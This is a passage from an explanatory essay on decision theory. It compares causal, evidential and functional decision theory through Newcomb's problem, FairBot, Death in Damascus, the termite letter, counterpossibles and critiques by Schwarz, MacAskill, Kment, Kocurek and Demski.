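The theories disagree about a program that makes its own decision after its code is fixed. Suppose such a program uses CDT and plays FairBot. It cannot change what FairBot will prove about it, so it defects. FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too, and each gets 1. An FDT program would cooperate, because if its function returned "cooperate", FairBot could prove this and would cooperate too, and the program would get 2. An EDT program that understood FairBot would also cooperate. This is Newcomb's problem with a theorem prover as the predictor, and Barasz and colleagues say they drew inspiration from alternatives to CDT and EDT proposed for Newcomb's problem.

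They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may need impractically long computations, although versions that search only proofs up to some large enough length also cooperate. No program can do best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. In games with several good outcomes, programs like these still have to bargain over which one to choose, so they would not help someone whose opponent demands $9 of the $10.

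### Agents that predict themselves

Similar agents may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code if they can learn how alike they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of agents that do this. Standard theories of learning agents treat an agent's policy as separate from the world it tries to predict. The agents in this theory have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions along with everything else.

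When one of these agents considers an action, it treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in. If it thinks another agent may be running a similar program, it takes its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as evidential reasoning. In their model of repeated games, the players in each possible universe choose independently, given what has happened so far. Their choices are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because it doesn't know which universe is real.

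An agent needs some reason to suspect that others are like it. Meulemans and colleagues provide one by having the agent assign higher starting probabilities to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which one program runs twice has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs. They prove that, with these starting probabilities, the agent's policy always carries some information about its surroundings.

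Meulemans and colleagues' main result about behaviour assumes that each agent gives some probability to the universe it is in. This condition is demanding because that universe contains other agents who are forming beliefs about the first one. They prove that an idealised predictor can satisfy it while considering every universe that a computer could simulate. Agents that meet the condition eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens.

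The theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not cooperation. An agent defects if it believes the two choices are too weakly linked, given the game's payoffs. An agent that always cooperates never tests its belief that its copy would also have defected if it had defected.

For a supporter of FDT, the result is mixed. These agents cooperate with their copies without imagining that a function gives an output it does not, and they learn from ordinary experience which other agents resemble them. FDT has no comparable method for learning what depends on an agent's decision function. But these agents treat their own actions as evidence, so they would presumably pay the predictor who sends the termite letter, whereas an FDT agent would not.

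## Choices as outputs of computations

The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory are part of the universe they are trying to predict, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Supporters of FDT start from the same idea, often called embedded agency, and use it to make an argument that does not depend on payoffs.

When an agent deliberates, her brain or processor carries out a computation. Other systems can carry out the same computation, such as a copy of her program or a predictor working through a model of her. If the computation had a different result, it would have that result wherever it ran. So the agent cannot act differently while every other system that computes her decision stays the same, unless one of the systems malfunctions.

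Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difference between CDT and FDT in terms of types and tokens. The word "the" is a type, and each "the" on a printed page is a token of it. A CDT agent imagines changing one token, the movement of her own hand, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's advice looks less odd to someone who thinks of decision-making "as a natural phenomenon like any other" and asks how the whole universe would look if the decision came out differently, but they only sketch this view.

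### Hypotheticals that contradict the agent's beliefs

A CDT agent in Death in Damascus knows that Death will meet her wherever she goes. Yet when she evaluates fleeing, she imagines that Death's location is unrelated to hers, so fleeing seems to give her a chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares think this mismatch between what she believes and what she imagines is a reason to doubt CDT, in addition to the money CDT costs her.

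In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an anonymous correspondent feels that a sensible CDT agent would notice that she cannot escape Death and find some other way to decide. Soares replies that the CDT formula rules this out, because it makes her evaluate each act as if the act were independent of everything it does not cause. To take Death's accuracy into account, she would need hypotheticals that respect a logical constraint as well as the causal ones, and FDT supplies these.

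The correspondent also suspects that the problem is inconsistent, since no agent can both correctly predict where she will go and respond in the best way to that prediction. Soares answers that this is true only if CDT's hypotheticals define what is best. An FDT agent expects to stay in Damascus and does stay, and her beliefs give her no reason to leave.

With a fallible predictor, the CDT agent's hypotheticals are possible, but they still conflict with her beliefs. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and is undecided, so she gives the opaque box a 50 per cent chance of being full. She keeps that probability when she imagines taking one box and when she imagines taking both. In each hypothetical, then, the predictor has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, although she believes that he is right 99 per cent of the time.

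A causal decision theorist can reply that saying what would happen if someone took one box is different from predicting what will happen. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes an ordinary box that is already empty and a predictor who has made mistakes before. He says that, by the normal rules of English, if someone took only that box, she would get an empty box, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have to say that she would find a million dollars in it. He advises them to drop all claims about what would happen if the agent took one box, and to say only that she should suppose that FDT recommends taking one. They could accept this advice without losing the argument, because the rules of English don't determine which supposition should guide a choice.

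### Determinism

A critic might call an FDT agent deluded because she behaves as though she could control mathematical functions and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the objection applies equally to a CDT agent in a deterministic world, who can perform only one act but decides by imagining several. They argue that if an FDT agent cannot "control" what her function returns, then a CDT agent cannot control what her hand does either.

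Soares makes the same point in the MIRI exchange. Any deterministic decision procedure has to consider options it will not select, so he thinks reasoning about impossible situations is not in itself a fault in a theory. The dispute is over which impossible situations to imagine. He argues that "all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions," and describes a program that lists its options, works out what would follow from each and returns the best. Returning a worse option would contradict the program's own code.

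Soares applies this to the termite letter. To predict the agent, the letter-writer has to imagine her receiving the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay there, that case is contradictory, because the letter goes to refusers only if they have termites. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked," because the contradictory case never arises.

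The comparison between the two theories is not exact, however, because their followers give up different things. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment explains what a causal decision theorist has to give up. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together settle what an agent does, so a different act cannot fit both the actual past and the actual laws. On David Lewis's account, she should imagine a world just like ours until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" breaks the laws, such as the firing of a neuron that would otherwise not have fired. Other philosophers keep the laws and let the past differ slightly all the way back.

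| How the agent imagines a different choice | What she keeps | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Small miracle (CDT) | nearly all of the past | a law of nature |
| Altered past (CDT) | the laws | the actual past |
| Different output (FDT) | the past before any prediction, and the laws | a truth of mathematics |

Worlds of the first two kinds are possible, since the universe could have had a different past or different laws, but no possible world contains a function that returns a different output than it actually does. The comparison therefore shows that a hypothetical can be useful even if it conflicts with the facts, but not that FDT's hypotheticals are as well behaved as CDT's.

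Abram Demski tried to close this gap in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a causal decision theorist's hypotheticals must be mathematical too. Another commenter replied that a physicist can describe a system with equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. That change would violate the equations, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

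### Betting on the past

Supporters of FDT have better evidence that CDT's hypotheticals go wrong in a deterministic world. Kment discusses a bet, devised by Arif Ahmed, that involves no predictor. An agent who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Either way, she is betting on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that she will keep it down.

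| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her arm | gains $10 | loses $1 |
| Keep it down | gains $1 | loses $10 |

P is about yesterday, so a CDT agent who thinks in terms of small miracles holds it fixed. If its probability is *p*, she values raising her arm at 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11*p* − 10. She raises her arm because doing so leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false. But if she raises it, P is false, so she is certain to lose $1, whereas keeping it down would have guaranteed her a gain of $1.

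She could avoid this loss by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary, but Kment shows that she would then lose a slightly different bet. In that bet, P is a claim about the laws that refers to yesterday's state as it actually was. Because she holds the laws fixed, raising her arm once again seems $9 better.

An FDT agent seems to escape both bets. She can hold yesterday's state and the laws fixed and ask what they would lead to if her function returned "raise". They would lead to a raised arm, so P would be false and she would lose $1. If her function returned "keep it down", P would be true and she would gain $1. This works only if her diagram has an arrow from her function to the facts about what the past leads to. The arrow is plausible, because anyone working out what yesterday's universe leads to would have to work out her decision in the process.

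Kment instead concludes from these bets that a rational agent should hold fixed everything her decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. She should reason as an EDT agent does if she assumes that these facts determine her act, and as a CDT agent does if she assumes that they don't. If she is unsure, she should average the two evaluations, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. An agent certain of determinism would presumably take one box in Newcomb's problem, but would also pay when the termite letter arrived. So someone can reject CDT because it relies on impossible scenarios and still end up closer to EDT than to FDT.

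### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible, and FDT agents appear to need counterpossibles for every choice they make. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that mathematicians use such suppositions to reach a contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive something absurd and conclude that there is none. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

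He has two further worries. An agent who supposed a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic would have probabilities that break the usual rules, because her supposition would contradict what she is certain of. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem. If its answers to other problems change too, she might choose an act here because of the benefits of choosing some other act elsewhere.

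MacAskill thinks the natural way of imagining a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 does not help FDT. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so the world he imagines has no atoms or electrons, and nothing in it has any value.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned a different output. People already do this fairly well when they notice that someone is trying to predict them.

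The mathematicians' case differs slightly because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may already know what her function returns when she imagines it returning something else. Demski says researchers have made real progress on assigning probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims, but that so far this yields only something closer in spirit to EDT. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention colleagues who hope to condition on logical facts directly, which would make FDT a kind of evidential theory.

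### Avoiding counterpossibles

*Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* argues that most agents can use functional decision theory without supposing anything impossible. The phrase "the number of planets" can refer either to eight or to however many planets there might have been. Eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there could have been nine. Similarly, a particular function could not have returned a different output, but "the function my brain computes" could have, because the agent's brain could have computed another function.

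This second reading suits human beings, because hardly anyone knows exactly which function their brain computes. Kocurek, who favours CDT but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument, finds that this reading still leads an agent to take one box, smoke in the lesion case and stay in Damascus. The supposition is much like the one Schwarz recommended, "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*".

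Kocurek's reading has a drawback in the case of the two machines that distant civilisations built independently. Neither machine influenced the other, so if one had computed a different function, the other's function would have stayed the same. A machine that reasons in Kocurek's way would therefore hold the other's choice fixed and defect. This reading makes FDT respectable by giving up the cases that distinguish it from theories about dispositions.

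It also fails for an agent who is certain which function she computes and would stay certain whatever she supposed about its output. Kocurek thinks this is rare among people, though it might be true of a decision theorist who is certain she follows her own theory. It may well be true of artificial agents that can read their own source code, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for such agents.

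For these agents, Kocurek surveys several accounts of counterpossibles. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them all by similarity to ours. Others extend causal diagrams to include facts that could not have been otherwise, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek prefers to treat a counterpossible supposition as a change in what words mean. If "planet" still covered Pluto, there would be nine planets, and we can work that out without imagining any change in the sky. An agent could likewise reinterpret the terms that describe her function and see what else comes out true.

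This answers Schwarz's worry about probabilities. A theorist can use "not" in the ordinary way while describing an agent whose "not" follows unusual rules, so the agent's probabilities obey the usual axioms as the theorist states them. But the agent could reinterpret her terms in a vast number of ways, and Kocurek concedes that which ones are reasonable depends on context. The method doesn't pick out the reinterpretation she needs in Newcomb's problem, which must change both her choice and the predictor's model of her while leaving the rest of arithmetic alone.

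Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which diagrams or rankings bring them the most utility. That could work in practice, but it would leave supporters without an argument independent of payoffs, because the payoffs would determine which hypotheticals were correct.

### Which function a physical system computes

Even with a theory of counterpossibles, an FDT agent has to know which other systems compute her function. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might add the numbers and then reverse the sign of the answer, or it might compute the same function as ours in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers. He thinks the physical facts alone don't determine which function each calculator computes, because that depends on how people read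 its display. If so, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's function depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

A commenter replies that the two calculators match perfectly under a simple translation. A French-speaking simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" is still a simulation of someone who says "two boxes". The simulation may use more electricity than the person does or run at a different speed, but those differences would matter only if the predictor's payments depended on them.

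This seems right about the calculators, because the foreign display depends on the same sum as ours however one reads it, so FDT does not need to settle whether the two functions are identical. MacAskill's harder case is a process that matches the agent's function by accident. He says that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a program. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function under one such mapping, she would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined choosing differently, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

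Demski accepts that a successful theory must not have this result, and he calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such a theory. A supporter could require the match to hold for many inputs. If the economy's behaviour fitted the agent's choice in only one problem, the match would be a coincidence, like the two pink calculators. But she would have good reason to treat the economy as a very strange copy if the match held in every problem she might face. This requirement excludes the most contrived mappings but leaves open how many inputs are enough.

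Demski also argues that people need facts about computation for other purposes. He thinks that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, so anyone who denies that there are facts about computation also has trouble accounting for suffering. This argument will persuade only readers who already think that suffering depends on computation.

### Predictors who go by traits

The argument applies only to predictors who compute something about the agent's reasoning. MacAskill describes some who don't. One knows how the agent has acted before. Another paints the $1,000 box green because he knows that green is her favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave the box behind. An FDT agent facing such predictors has to decide what her decision function includes. If it includes her weakness for green, the second predictor does know something about that function, though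 he has never modelled her deliberation.

MacAskill bases an objection on this by imagining that the process S, which both inclines people to take one box and fills their boxes, gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who models their reasoning. An FDT agent takes both boxes when S is simplest and one box when it is most complicated, so at some point a tiny physical change must reverse her choice. He finds it implausible that such a change could matter so much.

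The MIRI staff member who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that decisions often switch suddenly. If one hotel slowly raises its price, at some point a guest will switch to the other. But the two hotels are about equally good then, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. In MacAskill's series, by contrast, if each process either computes the agent's function or does not, one small change turns taking one box from a loss of $1,000 into a gain of $999,000.

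The hotel comparison works better if the agent is unsure whether the process computes her function. With these payoffs, she switches to taking one box when the probability *r* that it does reaches 0.1 per cent. At 0.09 per cent, taking one box is only $100 worse than taking both. As the process comes to look more like a predictor, *r* rises gradually, and near the switching point she can lose only a little by either choice.

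An agent who knew every physical detail of the series would not have this uncertainty, so for her the dependence itself would have to come in degrees. Demski shows how it might, using MacAskill's example of a predictor who bases predictions on nationality. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that inclines them to take both boxes, and the agent is one of them. If her reasoning led her to take only one box, theirs probably would too, and the Scottish average would shift a little. That might not be enough to change the prediction, in which case she should take both boxes. FDT's advice would then depend on how much of the predictor's evidence comes from people who reason as she does. That seems sensible, but nobody has worked out how to measure it.

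### Telling dependence from correlation

An EDT agent never imagines a reliable predictor failing just because she has changed her mind, so the complaint about impossible interventions does not apply to her. But if she is a program that can prove what she will do, her other options have zero probability and she cannot condition on them. Demski thinks EDT's supporters must eventually deal with this problem too.

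Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT for a different reason, which they illustrate with an agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learned that she had taken the $1, we would suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 with nothing else different, she would just be poorer. They conclude that an agent should not evaluate an act by what it would be evidence for.

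To replace EDT, FDT needs a rule for which correlations to keep. Nearly everyone can see that a prediction depends on the agent's function and a lesion does not. FDT still has no method for less obvious cases, and its proponents call this perhaps its largest open problem. Past choices alone won't reveal what depends on an agent's function, because the choices of two sisters with the same gene might match as often as those of two imperfect copies of a program.

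Demski thinks the problem may be less severe than it looks. He imagines a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might more easily infer that it controls the simulation than discover that the two run on separate computers and do not affect each other.

An experimenter can change a function's inputs and watch what else changes, although she can't make the function return a different output for the same inputs. Suppose she raises the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem to $999,000 for some players, and they take both boxes more often. If a predictor's forecasts for those players change too, he is probably following their reasoning, since forecasts based on eye colour would stay the same.

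An EDT agent could also use the results of this experiment, so the experiment would not distinguish EDT from FDT unless the predictor used a trait that the agent could not observe in herself. EDT and FDT agents would still disagree about the termite letter, where no experiment is needed to show that the presence of termites does not depend on the agent's reasoning.
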